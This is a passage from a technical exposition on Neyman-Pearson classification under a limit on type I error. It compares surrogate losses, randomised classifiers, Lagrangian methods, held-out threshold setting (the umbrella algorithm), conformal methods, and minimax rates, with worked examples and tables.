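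The journal version of Rigollet and Tong's paper separates these effects. It bounds the true excess type II error by the sum of three terms:

- the surrogate excess, which the theorem controls;
- the gap between the lowest surrogate type II error under the surrogate limit and the lowest under the true limit;
- a cost for keeping scores within a fixed range, which is zero for the hinge loss on [−1, 1].

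The gap in the second item does not shrink with more data. In the two-rule example, it equals 1 and accounts for the whole loss. For the blood marker at α = 0.1, the gap is 0.49 but the actual loss is only 0.125, so the bound can be far too high.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) makes a more general objection. The theory that justifies convex losses covers the error being minimised, but in general it does not extend to limits on quantities such as false positive rates. Replacing the true errors with convex losses may therefore give solutions that break the original limit or are too cautious. Rigollet and Tong's surrogate never falls below the true error, so its solutions cannot break the limit, but they can be too cautious, as the blood marker example shows.

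### Deciding by lot

Choosing between rules at random makes the trade-off curve convex without changing how the errors are measured. Suppose the best rule has a type I error of α and a power of 0.7. A classifier can lower the type I error to α − ν by applying this rule to each new case with probability 1 − ν/α and otherwise assigning the case to the null class. Its power then falls by the fraction ν/α. With α = 0.05 and ν = 0.01, the power falls from 0.7 to 0.56.

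Mixing a classifier with the never-flag rule is the simplest way to randomise, but seldom the best. Without randomisation, the coarse test with low, medium and high results detects 70% of class 1 at a limit of 0.10 but only 40% at 0.09. Two randomised rules have a type I error of exactly 0.09. Flagging medium and high results nine times in ten, and nothing otherwise, detects 63% of class 1, while flagging every high result and 87.5% of the medium ones detects 66%.

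A learner can use such lotteries without knowing the distributions. In the two-rule example, suppose 50 of 1,000 class 0 cases fall in [0, 0.05]. The true share of class 0 in the interval is then below 6.3% with 95% confidence. If the learner flags each case in the interval with probability 0.05/0.063, it stays within the limit unless the confidence bound fails. It also detects about 80% of class 1 when all of class 1 lies in the interval. A learner that can't randomise has to return the never-flag rule in at least 95% of samples.

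The same idea works for any finite class that contains the never-flag rule. A lottery's errors, both in the population and in the sample, are weighted averages of its rules' errors, so a bound on sampling noise that holds for every rule also holds for every lottery. The learner searches the lotteries whose sample type I error is at most α − ε0/2, where ε0 is the slack from the bound for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ0 − δ1, the chosen lottery's true type I error is at most α, and its detection rate falls short of the best lottery's by at most a fraction ε0/α of that rate, plus ε1 for noise in the class 1 data. For 65,536 rules, α = 0.05 and δ0 = 0.1, the fraction is as follows.

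| Class 0 cases | Slack ε0 | Largest fraction of detection lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.053 | no guarantee |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0053 | 11% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0017 | 3% |

These figures hold for every distribution, including those where a learner without lotteries has an excess that never shrinks.

### Objections to lotteries

A randomised classifier can give two identical cases different answers, which many users will not accept. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that this randomness can cause problems in practice, and prove upper and lower bounds on how well a deterministic classifier can imitate a randomised one. One practical problem is that people can keep trying until they get the answer they want. If a filter flags a certain spam message with probability 0.8, a spammer who sends it five times has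 a 67% chance of getting at least one copy through.

A lottery is best confined to as few cases as possible. When it mixes two rules, the draw matters only for cases on which they disagree. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that, for a wide range of performance measures, a classifier need only randomise at a single threshold of the estimated class probability. In the coarse test, only patients with a medium result would face a draw, and each would have the same chance.

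The measurements can also supply the randomness. Someone could decide whether to flag a case in the interval by, say, the sixth decimal of its value, which looks random but gives the same answer every time. This works only if the measurements are fine enough to split, so it doesn't help with a test that has three possible results. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that the 2019 procedure for removing randomness has a further drawback, because it typically gives similar individuals very different predictions. Patients whose markers differ only in the sixth decimal could reasonably object to being classified differently.

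A deterministic rule also has drawbacks, however. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, accept that such a rule is sometimes preferable even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the constraints. Under a strict limit on type I error, only the loss of accuracy is acceptable, and the two-rule example shows that this loss can be total.

### Cost weights and the rules they miss

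Many learning programs can't handle a limit directly but can minimise a weighted sum of errors. A common approach is to minimise R1 + λR0 and adjust λ until the type I error is acceptable. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how much type I error counts relative to type II error. This method finds the likelihood ratio rules when the distributions are known and any rule is allowed, but it can miss the best rule in a restricted class.

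Consider a class with three rules and a limit of 0.05.

| Rule | R0 | R1 | Cost at λ = 7 | Cost at λ = 8 | Cost at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-flag | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Bold | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The cautious rule is the best one within the limit, but it does not have the lowest weighted error for any weight λ. It beats never-flag only if λ is below 7.5, and the bold rule only if λ is above 8.33. A user who gradually raises λ therefore goes straight from the bold rule, which breaks the limit, to never-flag, which detects nothing.

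On a plot of R1 against R0, the cautious rule lies above the straight line between the never-flag and bold rules. Minimising a weighted sum of R0 and R1 is like sliding a straight edge up towards the points until it touches one, so it finds only the corners of their convex hull. Choosing between rules at random reaches the rest of the hull's edge. Using the never-flag rule or the bold rule with equal probability gives R0 = 0.05 and R1 = 0.60, which is better than the cautious rule.

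The value 0.60 is also the highest lower bound on the type II error that any multiplier gives. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and 0.70, the type II error of the best single rule. When the gap is positive, as it is here, adjusting the multiplier cannot solve the original problem.

### Learning with multipliers

Agarwal and colleagues wrote their paper for fairness constraints, but their method covers any limit on a rate within a group, including the type I error. They treat the problem as a game between two players. One sets the multipliers, increasing the penalty for whichever limits are broken, and the other trains a classifier under the current penalties. After many rounds, the method returns a randomised classifier that chooses at random among all the classifiers trained in those rounds.

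Their main theorem shows that, for most common classes of classifiers, the lottery's true error comes within about n^(−1/2) of the best possible, where n is the sample size. The lottery exceeds each limit by at most an amount that shrinks like nj^(−1/2), where nj is the number of cases to which that limit applies. This is relaxed control, version (d), because the method loosens the sample limits to allow for noise. The theorem also gives a generous upper bound on the number of rounds, each of which trains a classifier. With a single limit, getting within 0.02 of the best error and 0.01 of the limit, before counting sampling noise, could take nearly 300 million rounds.

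With a single limit, there is only one multiplier to choose. As a shortcut, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and picking one of the resulting classifiers, without randomising. In their experiments, this grid search closely matched the full method on test data. Although cases like the three-rule example can occur, the gaps on those data sets must therefore have been small.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number of classifiers in the random mixture. With m limits, at most m + 1 classifiers are enough, so a Neyman-Pearson problem, which has one limit, needs at most two. To find them, the user evaluates every classifier from the training run and solves a linear program for the best mixture.

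The same paper deals with the surrogate's overly strict limits by giving the two players different losses. Training by gradient descent requires a smooth loss, but setting the multipliers only requires evaluating the limits. The player who trains the classifier therefore uses the hinge loss, while the player who sets the multipliers counts actual errors. One experiment used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among high earners, the rate of positive predictions in each of four groups had to be at least 95% of the overall rate.

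| Method | Test error | Lowest group rate, training | Lowest group rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.2% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge loss for both players | 15.5% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Hinge loss for training only | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Using the hinge loss throughout overshot the target by four percentage points and raised the error by 1.3 points. The split version met the target on the training data without losing accuracy, but fell slightly short on the test data. Its guarantee also has a weakness, because the theorem compares the result only with the best classifier that meets the surrogate limits.

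These results all rely on randomised classifiers. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) aim for a single classifier. They first show that imposing the original limits on the sample can fail almost every time. In their example there are two candidate models, and the better one meets two limits exactly. Sampling noise tightens one limit whenever it loosens the other, so the better model breaks one of them in virtually every sample. The learner must then choose the other model, whose loss is twice as high.

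Their alternative is to learn the multipliers from the data. It relies on the duality gap disappearing, which happens even with non-convex losses if no single measurement value has positive probability and the class is rich enough to allow one rule in any region and another elsewhere. Combining rules in this way can replace choosing between them at random. For example, if both classes are uniform on [0, 0.05], always flagging [0, 0.04] gives the same error rates as flagging the whole interval with probability 4/5.

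A neural network can only approximate a class this rich, so some loss of performance may remain however much data there is. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) calls this near-PACC learnability and explains that the learner gives up optimality but not feasibility, which here again means meeting each limit up to a slack that shrinks with more data. The 2021 theorem also requires losses that change gradually with the classifier's output. A count of errors does not change gradually, so for type I error the theorem applies only to a smooth substitute.

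Even without a duality gap, the right multiplier may not single out a good classifier. Suppose class 0 is uniform on [0, 1], class 1 is uniform on [0, 0.1], and the limit on false alarms is 0.05. The best rule flags half of [0, 0.1] and detects half of class 1. The matching multiplier is 10, but with that multiplier, flagging any part of [0, 0.1] lowers the miss rate by exactly as much as it raises the false-alarm penalty. Never flagging, flagging half and flagging all of it therefore give the same sum of miss rate and penalty. More generally, Rahimi and colleagues explain that without convexity, the multipliers determine only an average of the error rates of several near-optimal classifiers. They prove that this problem disappears if the minimum of the penalised objective varies smoothly with the multiplier, which in the Neyman-Pearson problem holds when the likelihood ratio has no ties.

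Their own learner uses very flexible function classes that grow with the sample. The sample size it needs depends on the unknown distributions, and they prove that for such classes no single size is enough for all distributions, even without any limits.

Another remedy is to add a penalty that applies only to violations, which makes the objective non-linear in R0. In the three-rule example, with a penalty of 100 times the square of any excess over 0.05 and λ set to 6, the objective is 1.00 for never-flag, 0.94 for the cautious rule and 1.05 for the bold one, so the learner picks the cautious rule. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses such a method, the augmented Lagrangian, and proves that it removes the fixed loss of performance in near-PACC learning. Rahimi and colleagues object that it relies on more restrictive technical conditions and that the user has to tune the size of the penalty.

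### How hard the computation is

Finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample is NP-hard when the number of measurements is not fixed, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. A limit on type I error doesn't make this easier. An algorithm for the Neyman-Pearson problem would also solve the ordinary one, because we could run it for each of the n0 + 1 sample limits 0, 1/n0, 2/n0, ..., 1 and pick the solution with the fewest mistakes overall.

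Lotteries don't avoid this difficulty. If the class is a short list of rules, the best lottery can be found by solving a small linear program. But for linear classifiers or neural networks, the game methods must solve a weighted version of the same hard problem at each setting of the multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues assume access to a program that solves it. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan call their own version of this assumption unrealistic, and in practice they use gradient descent, which has no guarantee on non-convex problems. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of the reductions approach, which only turns one non-convex problem into another in the setting that paper studies.

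When one player uses the hinge loss and the other counts errors, their interests are no longer directly opposed. Computing a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is believed to be intractable for such games, even with finitely many strategies. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan prove that a weaker type of equilibrium is enough for their guarantee, and that an efficient algorithm finds one if the objective and the surrogate limits are convex.

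Rigollet and Tong's program is convex in the weights, so standard software can solve it. This remains an advantage even where the surrogate greatly reduces detection.

### Chance-constrained optimisation

In the chance-constrained problem mentioned earlier, an engineer minimises the cost f(λ) over all designs λ that satisfy

P(F(λ, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

where ξ stands for the random conditions and F is positive when the design fails. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the design is the classifier, ξ is a random class 0 case, and failure means flagging it. One difference is that the engineer knows the cost of each design, while the learner has to estimate the type II error from data.

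Even if F is convex in λ, the set of designs that meet the limit may not be convex. András Prékopa and others found distributions of ξ for which it is. Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach doesn't restrict the distribution of ξ. It draws a sample of conditions and requires the design to succeed under all of them. For the blood marker, this means setting the cut-off at the highest class 0 value in the sample. With 1,000 class 0 cases, the cut-off is typically about 3.2 and the test detects about 12% of class 1, compared with 64% for the best test at α = 0.05. Drawing more cases tends to raise the cut-off and reduce detection further.

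Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro proposed a different method in 2006. They replace the probability of failure with the average of a convex function φ(F(λ, ξ)) that is never smaller, so any design that passes the new test also meets the original limit. Rigollet and Tong's surrogate does the same for type I error. But Nemirovski and Shapiro's calculations require knowing a good deal about the distribution of ξ. Rigollet and Tong combine their idea with sampling, and require

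φ(F(λ, ξ1)) + … + φ(F(λ, ξn)) ≤ nα − κ√n

for n observed conditions. The chosen design then meets the original limit with high probability, and its extra cost, compared with the best design under the convex version of the limit, shrinks like √(log M/n). The theorem covers designs that divide a total among M options, such as an order split among M suppliers, where F is the weighted average of the options' individual outcomes.

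The printed bound on the extra cost is 4φ(1)κ/((1 − ε)α√n), where εα is a convexified limit that some design can meet. It cannot be correct for every cost function, because doubling all prices would double the extra cost but leave the bound unchanged. In the classification proof, φ(1) is the largest possible value of the objective. For a general design problem, the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost must replace φ(1).

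## Setting the threshold on held-out data

A learner can also work with the true errors and a deterministic classifier if it sets some class 0 data aside. It uses the rest of the data to train a score, a number that is higher for cases that look more like class 1. It then uses the cases set aside, called held-out cases, to choose the threshold above which the classifier flags a case. Logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks all produce such a score. Tong, Feng and Li, who ran the blood marker simulation with 1,000 data sets, call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any of these techniques.

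### The umbrella algorithm

1. Split the class 0 data at random into two halves.
2. Train any scoring method on one half together with all the class 1 data.
3. Score the n class 0 cases in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T(1) ≤ … ≤ T(n).
4. For each rank k, add up C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j) over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Call the sum v(k).
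5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every new case that scores above T(k).

The true type I error exceeds α with probability at most v(k). Suppose the scores are continuous, and let q be the score exceeded by a share α of class 0. The type I error exceeds α when T(k) is below q, which happens when at least k of the n held-out scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the probability of this is the binomial sum v(k). If some scores are tied, v(k) is still an upper bound.

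This argument assumes that the scoring function is fixed, so the held-out cases must not be used to train it. They must also be independent draws from the same class 0 distribution as future cases. The rank k depends only on n, α and δ, so the algorithm sets it before using any scores. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for searching over thresholds, unlike guarantees based on uniform convergence.

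Suppose there are 200 held-out cases and α and δ are both 0.05. A rule with a true type I error of exactly 5% flags 10 of the 200 on average. It flags four or fewer with probability 2.6%, and five or fewer with probability 6.2%. Only the first probability is below δ, so the threshold may flag at most four held-out cases, which makes k = 196.

The most cautious choice is k = n, where the threshold is the highest held-out score and none of these cases is flagged. Its violation probability is (1 − α)^n, so the algorithm can meet the guarantee only if

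n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Limit α | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Dividing α by ten requires about ten times as many held-out class 0 cases, while reducing δ requires a much smaller increase. A rule that flags slightly more than 5% of class 0 has about a 5.1% chance of flagging none of 58 cases, so even a perfect result on 58 cases doesn't rule out a violation at δ = 0.05. A better method of analyzing the same data would not remove the need for a minimum sample size.

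But a more cautious threshold detects fewer class 1 cases. By the earlier ranking argument, a new class 0 case scores above T(k) with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is the average true type I error. The table shows this average for α = δ = 0.05, and the share of class 1 cases detected by a blood marker cut-off with that type I error.

| Held-out class 0 cases | Cases the threshold may flag | Average true type I error | Class 1 detected at that error |
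|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 63% |

Setting the threshold on 200 held-out cases lowers detection by about 12 percentage points from the best test's 64%. Running the method of Cannon and colleagues at a reduced limit could lower detection as much, even with 10,000 class 0 cases.

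### Results on simulated and real data

In the blood marker simulation, at least 95% of the cut-offs from the umbrella algorithm kept the limit, compared with only about half of those set on the sample error. Tong, Feng and Li also tried a method that many practitioners would consider safe. They measured each cut-off's type I error on a separate test set and chose the cut-off with the highest error that did not exceed 5%. About 30% of the resulting classifiers still had a true type I error above 5%, because a separate test set is also subject to sampling noise.

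Another simulation compared six scoring methods on data sets of 1,000 cases with three measurements each. With α and δ at 0.05, between 2.0% and 3.6% of the classifiers exceeded the limit, depending on the method and the model that generated the data. The average type I error was about 2.8% for every method, which matches the ranking argument's result when the threshold may flag six of 250 held-out cases.

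The methods differed much more in type II error. When the data came from a logistic model, logistic regression missed 33.4% of class 1 and random forests missed 45.1%.

Tong, Feng and Li also tried repeating the split up to 15 times and combining the resulting classifiers by majority vote. This made the type II error vary less from one data set to another, and with 15 splits at most 0.5% of the combined classifiers exceeded the type I error limit. The proof covers only a single split. A majority vote can have up to twice the average type I error of its members.

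They then applied the algorithm to gene measurements from 498 neuroblastoma samples, a larger data set than the one Zhao and colleagues used. The protected class was the 176 high-risk samples, and α and δ were both 0.1. The table compares three thresholds for each scoring method: the one that minimises overall error, the one that holds the sample type I error to 10%, and the one set on held-out data. The figures come from repeated random splits into training and test data.

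| Scoring method | Threshold | Type I error | Splits over the limit | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | Lowest overall error | 9.4% | 42% | 3.8% |
| | Sample limit | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| | Held-out | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forests | Lowest overall error | 12.5% | 66% | 5.7% |
| | Sample limit | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| | Held-out | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Lowest overall error | 10.6% | 54% | 14.4% |
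| | Sample limit | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| | Held-out | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

Random forests with a sample limit did worst, probably because they fit their training cases so closely that errors on those cases are a poor guide to errors on new ones. The 11% for random forests with a held-out threshold does not contradict the guarantee, because it was measured on about 44 high-risk test samples, and a classifier within the limit can exceed 10% on so few by chance.

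An experiment in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* looks like a more serious exception, but chance variation in its test set could explain the result. The protected class was one category of clothing images, either T-shirts or sandals, and α and δ were again 0.1. Classifiers from the umbrella algorithm exceeded the limit in 9% to 28% of repetitions. Their average error on the protected class was 8.2% to 8.9%, whereas the ranking argument gives about 7.6% for 300 held-out cases. All the repetitions used the same test images, about 1,000 of them from the protected class. With a test set of that size, the measured error can be off by this much by chance, and the same deviation then affects every repetition.

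Users with no type I limit in mind can choose one from a plot that Tong, Feng and Li propose. For each rank k, it shows the type I limit that the rank can guarantee and a range for its detection rate, estimated from held-out class 1 cases. They tried this on predicting mass killings by states, where only 60 of 6,365 observations were killings, the protected class. With 30 of those held out and δ = 0.1, the lowest limit the algorithm can guarantee is 7.4%. The plot suggested that with random forests, a limit of about 20% would keep the type II error to 40% or less. However, each guarantee holds for a rank chosen in advance, so a user who picks one after studying the plot has a weaker guarantee.

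### Many rules instead of two

In the two-rule counterexample, the only way to get below α was to flag nothing. With a continuous score, each threshold gives a different rule, and a small increase in the threshold lowers the type I error slightly and usually reduces detection only a little. This is why the loss for the blood marker shrinks from 12 points with 200 held-out cases to 1.4 points with 10,000.

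The impossibility result still holds for the two-rule class, where the score takes only two values. With α = 0.05 and 200 held-out cases, the algorithm flags the interval in only 2.6% of samples. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break the ties, and the resulting rule would flag cases in the interval at random. If all of class 1 lies in the interval, this randomized rule detects about half of class 1 on average.

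Ties may also explain the 76.3% in the table. Naive Bayes multiplies one likelihood ratio for each of the 43,827 gene measurements, so its estimated probabilities can be indistinguishable from 0 or 1. If many high-risk and low-risk samples share the top score, any threshold will flag all of them or none. The type I error of 1.9% fits this explanation, since the ranking argument gives about 6% for a score without ties.

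Even a continuous score fails if class 0 has a gap next to the best threshold, as in the earlier marker example, because the algorithm usually places the threshold above the gap.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how good the score is. If the score is a random number, the classifier meets the limit as reliably as any other but detects at most about 5% of class 1. Tong, Feng and Li acknowledge that any optimality result for the type II error requires assumptions about the distributions.

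### Conditions for coming close to the best rule

The NP oracle inequalities require both R0(ĥ) ≤ α and a shrinking excess R1(ĥ) − R1(h*), where h* is now the lemma's rule. A held-out threshold is enough for the limit on R0. The bound on type II error also requires a score that approaches the likelihood ratio L(x), and two conditions on how class 0 behaves near the best threshold η. For small t, they are

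margin assumption: P0(|L(X) − η| ≤ t) ≤ C0·t^a,

detection condition: P0(η ≤ L(X) ≤ η + t) ≥ C1·t^b.

The margin assumption limits how many class 0 cases have ratios near η, so a slightly wrong estimate of the ratio misclassifies few class 0 cases. The detection condition requires enough class 0 cases near η to locate it. Both can hold at once, as they do for the blood marker with a = b = 1, because the ratio has a positive, finite density in class 0 around 3.63.

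Tong proves the bound by splitting the excess type II error into two parts:

R1(ĥ) − R1(h*) = E0[|L(X) − η|; ĥ and h* disagree] + η·(α − R0(ĥ)).

E0 is an average over class 0, with cases counted as zero where the two classifiers agree. The other term is the type II error that comes directly from staying below the limit. For a blood marker cut-off with a type I error of 2.5%, the first term is about 3 percentage points and the second about 9. A learner must therefore keep its type I error at or below α, but close to it.

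Tong's learner estimates the ratio by smoothing the data and sets its threshold on held-out cases. If the densities have smoothness 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives), a = b = 1 and there are d measurements, the excess is of order

(log n0/n0)^min(1/2, 4/(4+d)) + (log n1/n1)^(4/(4+d)).

With ten measurements the exponent is 0.29, so halving the excess takes about 11 times as much data. If hardly any class 0 cases lie near the threshold, b is large and the general form of the bound is uninformative.

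Tong's threshold is also very conservative because it relies on a VC bound. With α = δ = 0.05, it needs about 52,000 held-out cases before the sample limit is positive, while the umbrella algorithm needs 59.

Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to data with thousands of measurements. They assume the measurements are independent within each class, so they only have to estimate one-dimensional densities, and they first screen out measurements that seem uninformative. They need the detection condition only on the upper side of η, whereas Tong needs it on both sides.

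This method also sets the threshold at a ranked held-out score, but it uses a formula to choose the rank. The formula requires at least 4/(αδ) held-out cases, where α is the error limit and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. When both are 0.05, the minimum is 1,600 cases. The formula then allows 48 of them to be flagged, while the exact binomial calculation allows 65.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, replaced independence with the normal model behind linear discriminant analysis. If only s of the d measurements matter, and with a = b = 1, their bound on the excess is of order

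n^(−1/4) + s²·log d/√(n0 + n1),

plus a much smaller term. Here n is the number of held-out class 0 cases, and n0 and n1 count only the training cases. Adding irrelevant measurements raises the bound slowly, because d enters through its logarithm. The two training samples appear as a sum because both help to estimate the shared covariance matrix, which is useful when class 0 is rare. But Tong, Xia and colleagues derive the detection condition from basic properties of the model only when s is at most 2. For larger s they have to assume it.

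In one simulation, each case had 2,000 measurements and each class had 300 cases. The error limit α and the allowed probability δ of exceeding it were both 0.1. The best possible rule misses 10% of class 1. Sparse discriminant analysis that ignored the limit missed 12.9% but exceeded the limit in every run. With a threshold set on held-out data, it missed 24.6% and exceeded the limit in 7.3% of runs. A support vector machine with the same kind of threshold met the limit about as often but missed 61.5%.

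### The cost of splitting the data

Held-out cases cannot be used to train the score, which is a problem when class 0 is small. Tong, Xia and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of mesothelioma, the more dangerous of two tumour types. With mesothelioma as class 0 and α = δ = 0.05, the umbrella algorithm would need 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, almost twice as many as the data set contains.

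Their alternative still holds some cases out, but it computes the threshold from the normal model instead of counting cases, so it has no minimum sample size. But it uses generous upper bounds for the mean and variance of the class 0 scores, which can make it far too cautious. In the simulation with 2,000 measurements, this threshold never broke the limit but missed 82.4% of class 1.

*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* uses the same model without holding out any data. With few measurements, its threshold is approximately

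m0 + s0·[z(1−α) + z(1−δ)·√(1/n0 + z(1−α)²/(2n))],

where m0 is the average class 0 score, s0 is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, n is the total number of cases, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Using m0 + s0·z(1−α) alone would break the limit about half the time. The extra term allows for the error in estimating the mean and the standard deviation. With 50 cases per class, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it moves the threshold from 1.64 to 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, where the type I error is 3.0%.

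The paper compares three methods at these settings, with three measurements. The best rule misses 33% of class 1.

| Method | Average type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out threshold, 45 of the 50 class 0 cases set aside | 2.2% | 61.0% |
| Normal model with splitting | 0.4% | 76.4% |
| Normal model without splitting | 3.1% | 44.8% |

The gain depends on the model. The guarantee without splitting is only approximate, failing with probability at most δ plus an amount that shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2). In simulations with normal data and δ = 0.1, the classifier broke the limit in 8% to 11% of data sets as the number of cases per class varied from 20 to 1,000. With heavy-tailed data it became too cautious, and the umbrella algorithm eventually detected more. In Huang's simulations with unequal variances, described earlier, it broke the limit far too often. (Huang's own corrections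 also avoid holding out data, but they apply to linear classifiers and are approximate too.)

If the number of measurements grows in proportion to the sample size, the excess type II error does not vanish unless the classes also move further and further apart. For example, with classes as far apart as in the blood marker example, one measurement for every four cases, and a 5% limit on type I error, the classifier misses at least 46% of class 1 even in very large samples, while the best rule misses 36%.

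On the lung cancer data, the method without splitting, using the 40 genes that best separated the classes, misclassified 10.4% of the less dangerous tumours at a type I error limit of 1%. It exceeded that limit in 3% of random train-test splits, below the allowed δ of 5%. But each test set contained only about nine mesothelioma cases. A classifier with a true type I error of 5% would make no mistakes on nine such cases 63% of the time, so this test can't confirm that the method meets a 1% limit.

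The spam data set contains 4,601 emails, with regular mail as class 0. When 5% of the emails were used for training, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the umbrella algorithm had too few held-out cases to set a threshold. The method that does not split the data missed 58.1% of spam and stayed within the limit in every repetition. With twice as much training data, it missed 55.0%, while a support vector machine with a held-out threshold missed 50.9%.

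A user who splits the data has to choose the proportions. Tong, Xia and colleagues try nine proportions from 10% to 90% and use cross-validation to find the one with the lowest type II error. They acknowledge that repeating this search for every new data set would lose control of the violation rate, because a low type II error can result from a threshold that is too low. They propose choosing the proportion on one data set and keeping it for all others, which doesn't help a hospital that has only one. The hospital could instead set the threshold for each proportion with δ/9 in place of δ, so that the guarantee holds whichever proportion it chooses. At α = δ = 0.05, each split would then have to leave at least 102 cases for setting the threshold, instead of 59.

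### Tensor data

Assumptions about the data's structure can also help a classifier learn more from the cases left for training. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent molecules as tensors, which are multidimensional arrays of numbers. In their main applications, the type I error is classifying a harmful compound as safe.

Treating such an array as one long list of measurements creates too many parameters. A 10 × 10 × 10 array has 1,000 entries, and a general covariance matrix for them has 500,500 distinct entries. If each of the three dimensions has its own 10 × 10 covariance matrix, the three matrices together have only 165. Liu and colleagues use this structure in a version of linear discriminant analysis and prove NP oracle inequalities for it. They also train a neural network on the arrays and claim that it controls the type I error, but they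 don't claim a similar bound on its type II error.

Both methods set their thresholds with the umbrella algorithm, so they still split the class 0 data. Liu and colleagues report that without this step, leading tensor neural networks may exceed the type I error limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy is high. With this step, Liu and colleagues' classifiers kept the error at the chosen levels on four sets of molecules.

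### Conformal methods and Learn-then-Test

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, also ranks held-out scores and sets its threshold at the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. By the ranking argument, a new class 0 case scores above this threshold with probability at most α. This provides control in expectation, version (c), rather than the control in probability, version (b), that the umbrella algorithm provides.

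With 200 held-out cases and α = 0.05, the conformal rank is 191 instead of 196, so the threshold flags nine held-out cases instead of four. The average type I error is 4.98%, and the blood marker test detects about 64% of class 1 instead of 52%. But the true type I error exceeds 5% in 45% of samples. Liu and colleagues reject controlling only the average error for this reason, and put the chance of exceeding the limit at around 50%. The conformal threshold also needs fewer held-out cases, at least 19 instead of 59.

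Learn-then-Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the error within the limit with at least a chosen probability. The user lists candidate settings in advance and, for each one, uses held-out data to test the hypothesis that its error is above the limit. After correcting for the number of tests, the user can choose any setting for which the test rejects this hypothesis. If the settings are thresholds for one score, the user can instead start with the highest and move down until a test fails to reject, which requires no correction. With a binomial test and closely spaced thresholds, this procedure stops at almost the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm, with four of 200 cases flagged.

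Learn-then-Test is more useful when there are several settings to choose or several limits to meet, because its tests do not require the candidates to form a single ordered list. Rava and Gang describe implementations for classifiers that may leave cases undecided.

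## How fast the excess type II error can shrink

Relaxed ERM brings the excess type II error down like √(V/n1), up to a logarithmic factor, where V is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers and n1 is the number of class 1 cases. Kalan and Kpotufe work out when another method could do better without any assumptions about the data. They judge each learner by its worst case, which is the pair of distributions P0 and P1 with the largest average excess. They then look for the smallest worst case that any learner can achieve:

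min over learners of max over (P0, P1) of the average of R1(ĥ) − β(α),

where β(α) is again the lowest type II error in the class at limit α. The speed at which this quantity falls as the data grow is called the minimax rate. For many classes it is √(V/n1), so no method can improve much on ERM. For others it is much faster, and for some the excess is zero from the start.

### Three-points-separation

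The rate depends on a geometric condition. A class separates three points if it contains two rules h1 and h2, and there are points x0, x1 and x2, such that:

- neither rule flags x0;
- h1 flags x1 but not x2;
- h2 flags x2 but not x1.

In other words, neither rule's flagged region contains the other's, and the two regions together leave something unflagged.

One-sided thresholds, "flag every x ≥ c", fail this test because, of any two such rules, the one with the lower cut-off flags everything the other does. Two-sided thresholds, which also include the rules "flag every x ≤ c", pass it. For example, of the points 0, 2 and −2, "flag x ≥ 2" flags only 2, and "flag x ≤ −2" flags only −2. Rules that each flag a single value also pass, since "flag only 1" and "flag only 2" both leave 3 unflagged.

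| Class of rules | VC dimension | Separates three points |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided thresholds | 1 | no |
| Single-point rules | 1 | yes |
| Two-sided thresholds | 2 | yes |
| One-sided thresholds on [0, ∞), plus "flag everything except 1" | 2 | no |
| Straight lines in the plane | 3 | yes |

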